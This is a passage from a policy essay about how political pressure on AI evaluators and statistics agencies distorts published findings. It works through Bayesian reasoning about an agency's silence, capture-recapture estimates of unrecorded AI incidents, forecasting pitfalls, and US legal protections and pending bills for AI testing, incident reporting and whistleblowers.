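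Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of an agency's tests find a dangerous capability. The agency publishes 30 percent of those results and 90 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 tests, 200 find a danger, and the agency withholds 140 of these. It also withholds 80 of the 800 reassuring results. Of the 220 results it withholds, 140 are therefore dangerous:

P(danger | silence) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 64%

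Under a blanket halt, the agency withholds all 1,000 results, 200 of which are dangerous. The probability that a given result is dangerous stays at 20 percent, so readers learn nothing new from the agency's silence about a particular model.

| What readers know | Probability of danger after silence (%) |
|---|---|
| A test took place, and the agency tends to hide dangerous results | 64 |
| The same, but there was only a 50 percent chance of a test | 28 |
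| A test took place during a blanket halt | 20 |
| A test took place, and the agency tends to publicise dangerous results | 3 |

The 28 percent figure also applies if readers know that a test took place but think a blanket halt and selective publication are equally likely. If more tests go unreported, readers can better judge which it is. An agency that publishes selectively in this way would withhold three results in a row only about 1 percent of the time, whereas a halted agency always would. After three known tests and no reports, readers should be almost sure of a halt. The probability of danger for each model then returns to nearly 20 percent, so a complete lack of reports can be less alarming than one missing report in a steady series.

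The last row swaps the publication rates, as might happen if a government wanted to expose the weaknesses of a rival country's models. Readers may need different rules for interpreting the same agency's output, depending on whose model is involved. For example, reports on Chinese models still came out after the reported halt at CAISI, so the absence of a report probably means something different for a Chinese model than for an American one.

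A halt in publication can also be evidence about the results. The 20 percent figure assumes that officials stopped publication for reasons unrelated to the results. If they were twice as likely to order a halt after a dangerous finding as after a reassuring one, the probability of danger in the latest test would be 33 percent.

### Innocent reasons for silence

Real publishers do not follow the theory closely. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes a study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In another study, restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while those rated slightly lower disclosed theirs to stand out. A publisher with a strong reputation may feel no need to prove itself. But *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which studies markets for AI systems, notes that sellers often delay or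 bury bad news or make it hard to understand.

Companies may also withhold evidence because it is confidential. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster.

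Readers of METR's report know that Anthropic removed some of the evidence, but they should not assume the worst the way Grossman's buyers would, because Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to remove the details whatever they showed. The redactions still matter for safety because, according to a METR passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they included some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. METR saw the evidence before drawing its conclusions, so readers can rely on its judgment to some extent, but they can't check it.

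*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also considers an arrangement in which evaluators announce a review, naming the developer, the purpose and the dates, but publish no findings. In the example above, such an announcement would raise the probability of danger after silence from 28 to 64 percent. However, the paper warns that outsiders might take a company's participation as evidence that its practices were adequate. That conclusion would be wrong if the agency tends to hide dangerous results.

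### What a change in incident counts means

If the number of recorded incidents falls from 200 to 150, incidents may have fallen by a quarter, or the share of them that gets reported may have fallen from 40 to 30 percent.

Increases are just as ambiguous. The Stanford AI Index's count rose from 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) takes this as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make sure it is safe. That may be true, but the counts don't establish it, because the reporting rate may also have changed. The true number of incidents rose by only 21 percent if the rate doubled over that period, but almost fivefold if it halved. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, public interest in AI leads to more reports, but journalists may cover each incident less as AI becomes routine. The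 study suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger effect, though nobody has measured it.

More use of AI can also produce more incidents without AI becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, therefore separate three factors:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × reporting rate

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare changes over time, because a constant reporting bias cancels out. For example, if use triples while recorded incidents only double, and the reporting rate stays the same, harm per use has fallen by a third. Political pressure would undermine this approach. If an order discouraged reporting halfway through the period, the drop in reports would look like a fall in harm.

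One of their examples concerns conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the researchers estimated that those entries covered two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of the increase probably comes from a few entries about large groups of people, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A single company's decision to disclose can therefore change the total by thousands.

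Incidents can also take months to reach a database, which makes the latest period look safer than it was. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the usual delay and scales up recent counts to allow for it. For instance, if 60 percent of incidents normally arrive within three months, 60 entries for the latest quarter suggest a final total of 100. This correction would be too small if a government had just made reporting slower.

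### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Analysts can use two separate lists of incidents to estimate how many are missing from both. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, traces the method to early studies of fish migration. In 1949, Chandra Sekar and Deming applied it to births and deaths, according to the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health.

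Suppose a regulator lists 60 incidents, a newspaper lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The newspaper found 20 of the regulator's 60, or one third. If it also found one third of all incidents, then its 50 incidents imply a total of 150:

total = (60 × 50) / 20 = 150

The two lists together contain 90 different incidents, so another 60 went unrecorded.

The method can withstand some kinds of suppression. If the regulator deletes half its list at random, about 30 incidents remain and about 10 of them overlap with the newspaper's. The estimate is still 150, though less precise. The regulator's implied reporting rate falls from 40 to 20 percent, so outsiders could notice the loss.

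A careful censor would not delete at random.

| Change to the regulator's list | Incidents left | Also in the newspaper | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 150 |
| Deletes 30 at random | 30 | 10 | 150 |
| Deletes 30 that the newspaper missed | 30 | 20 | 75 |
| Deletes 15 that the newspaper has and 15 others | 30 | 5 | 300 |

By deleting only incidents that no newspaper knew about, the regulator would halve the estimate and avoid contradicting any published story.

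#### Lists that share their sources

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Databases that draw on the same news stories violate this assumption. Suppose 150 incidents occur but journalists cover only 75, and two databases pick 60 and 50 of these independently. They will have about 40 in common, so the estimate will be 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, which is the number of incidents in the news and only half the number that occurred.

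This is a serious problem for AI incidents, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news reports. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, such databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. Both databases are therefore likely to record a failure at OpenAI and miss a similar one at a small firm in Brazil.

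The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used two incomplete official lists to estimate how many people the police killed in 2003–2009 and 2011. Of the deaths recorded, 1,681 were on both lists, 1,939 only on one and 1,704 only on the other. Assuming the lists were independent, the bureau estimated a total of 7,427. But Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, point out that 26 states relied solely on the media to find deaths for one of the lists, and a killing that made the news was probably more likely to be on the other list too. They measured how strongly such lists overlapped in five other countries and applied the results to the American data, which gave a total of about 10,000. The uncertainty is large. Using only the Colombian data, Ball and Lum, in *How many police homicides in the US?*, found a middle range of 7,931 to 13,965.

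Anyone can test how sensitive a two-list estimate is to this problem:

missed by both = D × (only on list A × only on list B) / on both

D is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if they tend to record the same incidents. In the example with 150 incidents, raising D from 1 to 3 increases the number of missed incidents from 60 to 180 and the total from 150 to 270. Researchers cannot determine D from two lists alone. With three or more, they can estimate the dependence between lists, but a third database built from the same news stories would not reveal incidents that no journalist covered.

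Confidential reports to regulators would make a better second list, but researchers would need enough detail to tell which incidents appeared on both lists. In *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, strict anonymity rules made it hard to check whether the researchers had matched records correctly. The anonymised yearly totals that California plans to publish will not allow any matching.

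### Forecasting from old measurements

AI capabilities change so quickly that an accurate measurement soon becomes misleading. If capability doubles every d months, a measurement that is m months old understates the current level by a factor of 2^(m/d). With an assumed doubling time of four months, a figure from six months ago is too low by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If an evaluator stops publishing in June, a reader who still relies on its last figure in December will make an error of about this size.

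The correction for an old figure depends heavily on the doubling time. In the original data of METR (2026), the "time horizon" of AI models, the length of task they can complete half the time, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A later estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 4.3 months. With a seven-month doubling time, a figure is too low by a factor of 1.8 after six months and 3.3 after a year. With a four-month doubling time, the factor after a year is 8.

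Measurements can become outdated or imprecise even without political pressure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model long after release, or skip it, because its capacity is limited. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks. Its upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate, so measurement error could matter more than a six-month delay.

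It is also unclear how well these measurements reflect ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they greatly overstate AI's performance on it. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But outsiders may also underestimate progress because they mostly see released models. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times once METR included unreleased models.

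### Forecasts that depend on a doubtful source

Forecasting questions need a resolution source, the publication that settles whether a forecast came true. If that source is under political pressure, forecasters have to predict what it will publish as well as what will happen.

Suppose a question asks whether the agency that publishes 30 percent of its dangerous results and 90 percent of the others will report a dangerous capability in a certain model, and silence counts as "no". If the chance of danger is 20 percent, the chance of a "yes" is only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. A good forecaster should answer 6 percent, which would badly mislead a reader who took it as the chance of danger. Cancelling the question if no report appears helps little, because only about 8 percent of published results are dangerous and the right forecast would therefore be 8 percent. Under a blanket halt, every such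 question would be cancelled and there would be no forecasts to score.

To reduce these problems, question writers need to state in advance which version of a figure counts and what happens if it is delayed. Four of the five published figures for US job growth in July 2023 were above 150,000, but the last was 148,000, so a question asking whether growth exceeded 150,000 could have resolved either way. The delay of the September 2025 jobs report would have left a question with an October deadline unanswered.

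A backup source helps if the question writer names it before anyone knows the result. For November 2026, a question about whether Turkish inflation exceeded 40 percent would resolve "yes" using figures from the independent group ENAG and "no" using those from the official statistics office. A writer who switched sources after seeing both figures would in effect be choosing the answer. The writer can also ask separately whether the source will publish at all, so that forecasters can say whether they expect a dangerous result or no publication.

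Careful wording can't make up for a measure that has become too imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast of the longest METR time horizon by the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone was wider than the range between those percentiles. Specifying METR's central estimate could give a question a clear answer, but chance might determine that answer.

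### How expected punishment changes what staff measure

The examples so far assume that staff run the same tests whatever they expect to happen to them. If they fear punishment for unwelcome findings, they may avoid the tests most likely to produce one. A simple model is that staff run a test only if

benefit of the test > chance of an unwelcome result × personal cost of that result

If an unwelcome result harms staff three times as much as running a test benefits them, they will drop every test with more than a one-in-three chance of such a result. Suppose an agency could run 60 tests, of which 40 have a 5 percent chance of finding a danger and 20 have a 50 percent chance. Running them all would find about 12 dangers, in 20 percent of the tests. Staff would instead run only the 40 tests with a 5 percent chance and find about two dangers, in 5 percent of the tests. The agency could publish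 every result on time and still give a false picture, and readers could not infer anything from withheld results because no results would be withheld.

Staff could also put less effort into the risky tests. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in a share s of attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, testers who stopped after five attempts would see no success 59 percent of the time. They could then truthfully report that the model had failed every attempt. To spot such avoidance, outsiders would need to know which tests an agency had stopped running and how many attempts it made.

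There is little direct evidence that evaluators or statisticians behave this way. The closest comes from workplace injuries, which BLS counts from employers' records. Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, compared injuries reported to BLS with workers' compensation claims in six states. Even assuming the two sources were independent, they estimated that the BLS survey captured only 51 to 76 percent of injuries serious enough to qualify for lost-time benefits. They suggest that employers may underreport because they fear a high injury rate will bring an inspection. But they do not know the main cause, and the same gap would appear if employers misunderstood the reporting rules.

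In that case employers, rather than the statisticians, had something to fear. *Allegations of Undercounting in the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (Ruser, 2010) describes how BLS responded to such findings by conducting and funding research into its own undercount. An agency can therefore investigate an embarrassing weakness in its own figures, at least when its staff do not expect to be punished for it.

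If staff expect penalties for hiding a danger, they are more likely to report it, so readers can take silence as somewhat reassuring. But such penalties may also discourage staff from testing for the danger, because nobody can accuse them of hiding a result they never obtained.

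## Institutional comparisons: which protections have held

Legal protections have rarely stopped a government determined to remove an official or withhold a figure. Several have made interference easier to see, and a few have attached serious consequences to it. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court issued a ruling that probably lets the president dismiss the heads of most federal agencies at will. American proposals to protect AI testing may therefore have to rely less on job security and more on duties to publish.

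### Fixed terms and removal only for cause

A fixed term protects an official only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. The BLS commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed", so President Trump could dismiss Erika McEntarfer after 18 months without having to show cause. The administration removed Peggy Carr, who ran the education statistics centre, in February 2025, though her term ran to 2027. In Greece, Andreas Georgiou completed his five-year term, but it did not protect him from prosecution.

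A stronger rule allows dismissal only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Congress had relied on such rules since 1935, when the Supreme Court upheld one for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Court struck down the same rule 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. This reasoning applies to FTC commissioners because the FTC issues binding rules and sues companies.

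The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar rules at dozens of other agencies as legally precarious. The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court voted 5–4 to keep Fed governor Lisa Cook in office while her case continues. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the alternative would turn for-cause protection into "little more than at-will employment", according to Ballotpedia. He relied on the Fed's distinct history, so a testing centre founded in 2023 would find it hard to make a similar argument.

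Statistical agencies may have a different argument. The Court left open whether its rule covers offices that hold no executive power, and cited a passage from Buckley v. Valeo (1976) that distinguishes gathering information from enforcing the law. BLS mostly gathers information, and CAISI tests models and makes recommendations. No court has decided whether Congress could protect their heads on this ground.

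The argument that Congress can protect CAISI's head from removal would weaken if Congress gave CAISI more authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a proposal for CAISI to license the organisations that audit AI companies, and licensing looks much more like executive power than testing does. Congress may have to choose between a testing body that can regulate and one whose head it can protect. It could also put the testers in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, whose head serves 15 years and can be removed only by Congress. Such a body could test and publish its results, but under a 1986 ruling it could not enforce laws.

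The ruling could matter more for career staff, who control the calculations and are the main reason to trust BLS figures since McEntarfer's dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court did not decide that question, so civil service protections still stand.

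Congress has also tried requiring notice instead of limiting the grounds for dismissal. The president must give it 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without either. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone. The Trust Regulation for statistical agencies relies on inspectors general to check compliance.

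### Release calendars and early access

Publishing a release calendar in advance prevents a government from choosing a convenient day. This protected the Bureau of Economic Analysis in November 2026, when it raised its growth estimate on a date it had announced long before, which made a charge of political timing hard to sustain. In Argentina, the protection failed in February 2026 because the economy minister postponed the new price index. But INDEC had announced the date, so everyone could see the postponement and ask why.

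Release calendars work better when politicians cannot see the figures early. A US rule from 1985 bars officials outside the statistical agency from commenting on major indicators until an hour after release. About an hour before the jobs numbers came out on 1 June 2018, President Trump, who had already been briefed on them, wrote that he was looking forward to seeing them. Bond yields rose immediately, and the numbers turned out to be good. Nobody was penalized for the early comment.

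British ministers and their advisers used to receive many official figures up to 24 hours before release, until the Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended the practice in July 2017. The economist Alexander Kurov and colleagues found that British markets had tended to move before releases in the direction the figures implied, and that this stopped when early access ended. This is unusually direct evidence that a protection worked, though it concerns leaks and not the accuracy of the figures.

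### Britain's statistics regulator

Britain separates the people who produce official statistics from those who judge their quality. A 2007 law created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than ministers. Its regulatory arm checks official figures against a code of practice and can withdraw their quality mark. It cannot fine anyone or order a correction, so its power depends on whether people care about its criticism.

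Crime figures provided the best test. In 2013 James Patrick, a London police constable, told a parliamentary committee that officers were recording serious offences as minor ones or not at all. The UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from police crime figures in January 2014. Inspectors then estimated that forces were failing to record 19 percent of the crimes people reported to them. By 2022 their estimate was under 8 percent. The authority did not discover the problem, but its decision gave Patrick's testimony official backing that police chiefs could not ignore.

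The UK Statistics Authority's criticism has had less effect on politicians. In 2017 its chair publicly accused Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, of "a clear misuse of official statistics" for repeating the claim that Britain would regain control of £350 million a week after leaving the EU. Johnson rejected the criticism and became prime minister two years later. Still, the authority had put an authoritative correction on record. When Trump called American statisticians' figures rigged, they had to leave the rebuttal to former commissioners.

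### Audits and sanctions from abroad

The IMF requires its members to supply accurate data. In February 2013 it censured Argentina for failing to do so, the first time it had taken that step against any country. It could then have barred Argentina from borrowing and suspended its vote. That threat was weak because Argentina had repaid its IMF loans in 2006 and was not asking for new ones.

The IMF's censure of Argentina had some effect, but the election of a new government did more. Argentina introduced a new price index in January 2014, after the IMF had set deadlines, but that index soon became unreliable too. The new government rebuilt it, using the censure as a clear list of what to repair, and the IMF lifted the censure in November 2016.

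The EU had more leverage over Greece but at first chose not to use it. After Greece admitted in 2004 that it had understated its deficits, the European Commission asked for the power to audit national accounts, and member governments refused. They agreed in July 2010, after Greece's false figures had helped set off a debt crisis. Eurostat can now inspect the records of public bodies when it suspects a problem. A 2011 law also allows fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP for misreporting debt or deficits.

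The EU fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the Valencia region had concealed health spending, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over the accounts of Salzburg. Both cases involved regional governments and small sums, so they do not show what would happen if a large state's finance ministry resisted. Eurostat's backing also failed to protect Andreas Georgiou, the former head of Greece's statistics office, from prosecution in Greece.

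No foreign body has comparable power over AI evaluations. The international network of government testers agrees on methods but cannot inspect a member's records.

### Several independent producers

Rival figures helped most in Argentina, where the public could use them instead of the false official ones. When the new government suspended the official index in January 2016, it directed users to the indices of the city of Buenos Aires and San Luis province until its replacement was ready. A country with a single producer would have had no figure for those months.

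This protection depends on producers that the government cannot punish. Argentina fined private economists, and in September 2026 the US government asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers. A law could guarantee several testers access to models before release, so that neither a company nor one government office could exclude them all.

### Legal protection for staff who report interference

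Insiders often notice interference before any auditor does. World Bank employees exposed the altered *Doing Business* rankings, and James Patrick exposed the manipulated police crime figures. Patrick faced disciplinary proceedings and resigned in 2014. The parliamentary committee praised his courage and condemned how the police had treated him, but it could not reinstate him.

American law looks stronger on paper. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars retaliation against most federal employees who report wrongdoing. A 2012 amendment also protects employees who report that officials are distorting or suppressing research, if they reasonably believe the interference is illegal, grossly wasteful or dangerous. A CAISI scientist who reported an order to suppress a finding about a dangerous model might well be protected.

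But the bodies that enforce the act are open to pressure from the president. Trump dismissed the head of the office that investigates retaliation in February 2025, and the board that hears appeals lacked enough members to decide cases for about six months that year. After the Slaughter ruling, rules that protect those officials from dismissal will be hard to defend.

The act also excludes intelligence agencies. Their staff may take complaints to an inspector general or to Congress under a separate law, which provides no appeal to an outside board. The June 2026 executive order gave the NSA a leading part in testing AI models, which moved some of that work to people with weaker protection.

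### Does legal independence make figures more accurate?

Economists have studied this question far more closely for central banks than for statistical offices. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that greater legal independence for central banks went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, frequent changes of central bank governor went with higher inflation. Researchers may learn little from a law that governments ignore, which is a reason to look at TurkStat's turnover, four heads in five years, before its statute.

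The evidence for official figures is less direct. James Alt, David Lassen and Joachim Wehner found in 2014 that European governments with more transparent budgets used fewer accounting tricks to meet EU deficit limits. Luis Martinez found no sign of exaggerated growth in countries that had joined the IMF's stricter data standard.

Neither result separates cause from effect, because honest governments may be the ones that accept such rules. Rich countries with strong courts are also likely to have both independent offices and accurate figures. A better test would be to study countries that outsiders forced to change their laws, such as Greece. Its lenders insisted on an independent statistics office, and its figures improved. But Greece also came under closer Eurostat inspection and got a new chief statistician at almost the same time, so nobody can tell how much the law contributed.

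### Whether elected governments should direct the work

The best argument for political control is accountability. The majority in Slaughter quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that divided executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If CAISI wastes money or ignores the most dangerous models, voters can blame only the president, so the president should be able to direct it.

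This argument supports control over an agency's budget and priorities, but not over its findings. Voters who want to hold a president responsible for unemployment need a figure that the president did not choose. British practice shows that the two kinds of control can be separated. A minister openly told the AI Security Institute to stop studying bias, and nobody has shown that he changed a result. The two can still overlap, since a government that chooses which models to test also influences what the public learns. Publishing such instructions would at least let people see who made the choice.

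Independence can also shield poor work. Britain's Office for National Statistics had strong legal protection, but the response rate to its labour force survey fell to about 17 percent, and it suspended the unemployment figures in October 2023 as a result. In a 2025 review, Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant, blamed most of the office's problems with economic statistics on its own decisions. He found that managers had favoured new projects over core figures and were reluctant to hear bad news.

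That failure is a good reason for outside scrutiny, but it is not clear that direct political control would have prevented it. The regulator, the Bank of England and outside economists complained, and the government and the statistics authority jointly commissioned the review. In the US, GAO persuaded BLS to publish a previously unpublished assessment of non-response. Neither remedy required a politician to choose a method or approve a number.

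### Proposals for AI reporting

Several bills in Congress would add protections for AI testing or incident reporting. None is known to have passed either chamber.

| Bill | Relevant provision | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Gives CAISI a basis in law | Cleared committee in June 2026; no floor vote by mid-September |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Gives CAISI a basis in law | Introduced in February 2026 |
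| FRONTIER Act (House) | Requires incident reports and outside audits | Introduced in July 2026; under revision in November |
| Secure AI Development Act (Senate) | Tests before release; voluntary incident reports | Introduced in July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act (House) | Requires NSA review before release | Introduced in November 2026; in committee |
| ROOT CAUSE Act (House) | Creates a board to investigate cyber and AI incidents | Introduced |
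| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (Senate) | Bars retaliation by AI companies | Introduced in May 2025; pending in November 2026 |

Bills that have not become law lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

#### A statutory basis for CAISI

The House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress appropriated for 2026. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), he hoped in September that the House would vote on a package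 of AI bills in December. The Senate has its own version, and an earlier one cleared committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

A statute would prevent an administration from abolishing CAISI by memo, and Transformer suggests that the stability might attract better staff. But the education statistics centre lost almost 90 percent of its employees despite having a statute. Any sum a statute authorised would also be only a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

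CAISI's statutory duties matter at least as much. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports putting CAISI into law but wants it to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A law written that way could make the centre permanent while its evaluations dwindled. Neither Roll Call nor Transformer mentions a duty to publish test results among the House bill's provisions. Without one, the White House could repeat its June 2026 instruction even after the bill became law.

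#### A duty to publish, with a narrow security exception

A duty to publish may be easier to defend in court than a rule against dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies' work. Congress could require CAISI to publish each evaluation within, say, 90 days of a model's release, unless a named official certifies in writing that a particular passage would help an attacker.

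Some findings should stay secret, but software security researchers limit secrecy with deadlines. Google's Project Zero, for example, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, with limited extensions. An exception could cover methods and unfixed flaws while leaving scores public, as CAISI's July reports did.

An exception for dangerous results could be used to withhold any result if the official who wants it withheld also decides whether it is dangerous. A public log of completed evaluations, with the model, the date and the reason for any withholding, would limit this.

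Even a clear legal duty to publish needs someone to enforce it. The Department of Homeland Security has stopped publishing reports that the law requires, and the Education Department published a required report eleven months late. In a 1998 case against the Federal Election Commission, the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that a statute entitled them to see. A publication law that expressly gave the public a right to see the information would be harder to ignore than one that only told the agency to publish it.

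#### Public summaries of classified tests

Classified testing is likely to grow. The American AI Security Act would make developers give the NSA their most powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. A secret score could delay a product worth billions of dollars, which would give companies and officials a stronger motive to influence the score.

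Since 2015, US law has required the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and to publish an unclassified summary if it withholds one. In October 2018 the court found that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages were unlawful, and officials released the opinion a year later. The requirement made an embarrassing finding public, but similar disclosures about AI models would be of little use after a year, because companies replace models within months.

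A useful summary of an AI test could be very short, giving the model, the date, whether the model crossed the government's danger threshold, and whether the developer made the recommended changes. The NSA would still control what was left out, so an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees would need to compare the summary with the full report.

#### An incident body apart from the regulator

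Aviation has two models for separating investigation from enforcement. Pilots report mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because the FAA found in 1975 that pilots did not trust it to run the scheme. The FAA generally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation, and NASA has received more than two million reports. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it could criticise the department's regulators. Trump dismissed one of the board's members in May 2025, but the board still went on to fault the FAA over a fatal collision near Washington that January.

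The ROOT CAUSE Act comes closest to this for AI. Its board would investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI, but it could not regulate, and its findings could not be used to hold anyone liable, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. That could ease the fear of lawsuits that keeps companies silent. However, the board would be part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is in the Department of Homeland Security.

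The department has had such a board before, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was created under a 2021 executive order. It published a harsh report on Microsoft's security in 2024. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating China's hacking of American telephone networks. Creating the new board by statute would make it harder to abolish, but after Slaughter the statute might not protect its members from being fired.

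Other bills treat incident reports mainly as a regulatory tool. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report incidents and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company might hesitate to describe a near miss frankly to a department that could suspend its model. The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was widening its reporting duties in November and might proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Secure AI Development Act would make reporting voluntary, according to their *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

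One solution is to report each event to two places. The regulator would receive a short compulsory notice, and the investigators would receive the full account under a promise not to use it for penalties. Congress would also have to bar the use of the account in lawsuits, which would make it harder for victims to prove their case.

#### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Most private employees in the US have legal protection only if they report a breach of the law, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve no breach of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal employees have had that standard for decades. California's SB 53 has a much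 higher threshold, protecting warnings about a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

The bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues cite the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as an example of the pressure on staff. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but someone with a less newsworthy complaint might have lost the money.

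Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who wrote the bill, joined the Democrat Chris Coons in June to propose nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley sought to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). His office lists 22 supporting groups, but Bill Cassidy, not Grassley, chairs the committee with jurisdiction over the bill.

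The law would mainly help reveal what companies conceal. It would protect an OpenAI engineer who told Congress that a report to the government had left out a dangerous result, but an NSA analyst who saw officials ignore the same result would still have only the weaker protections for intelligence staff.
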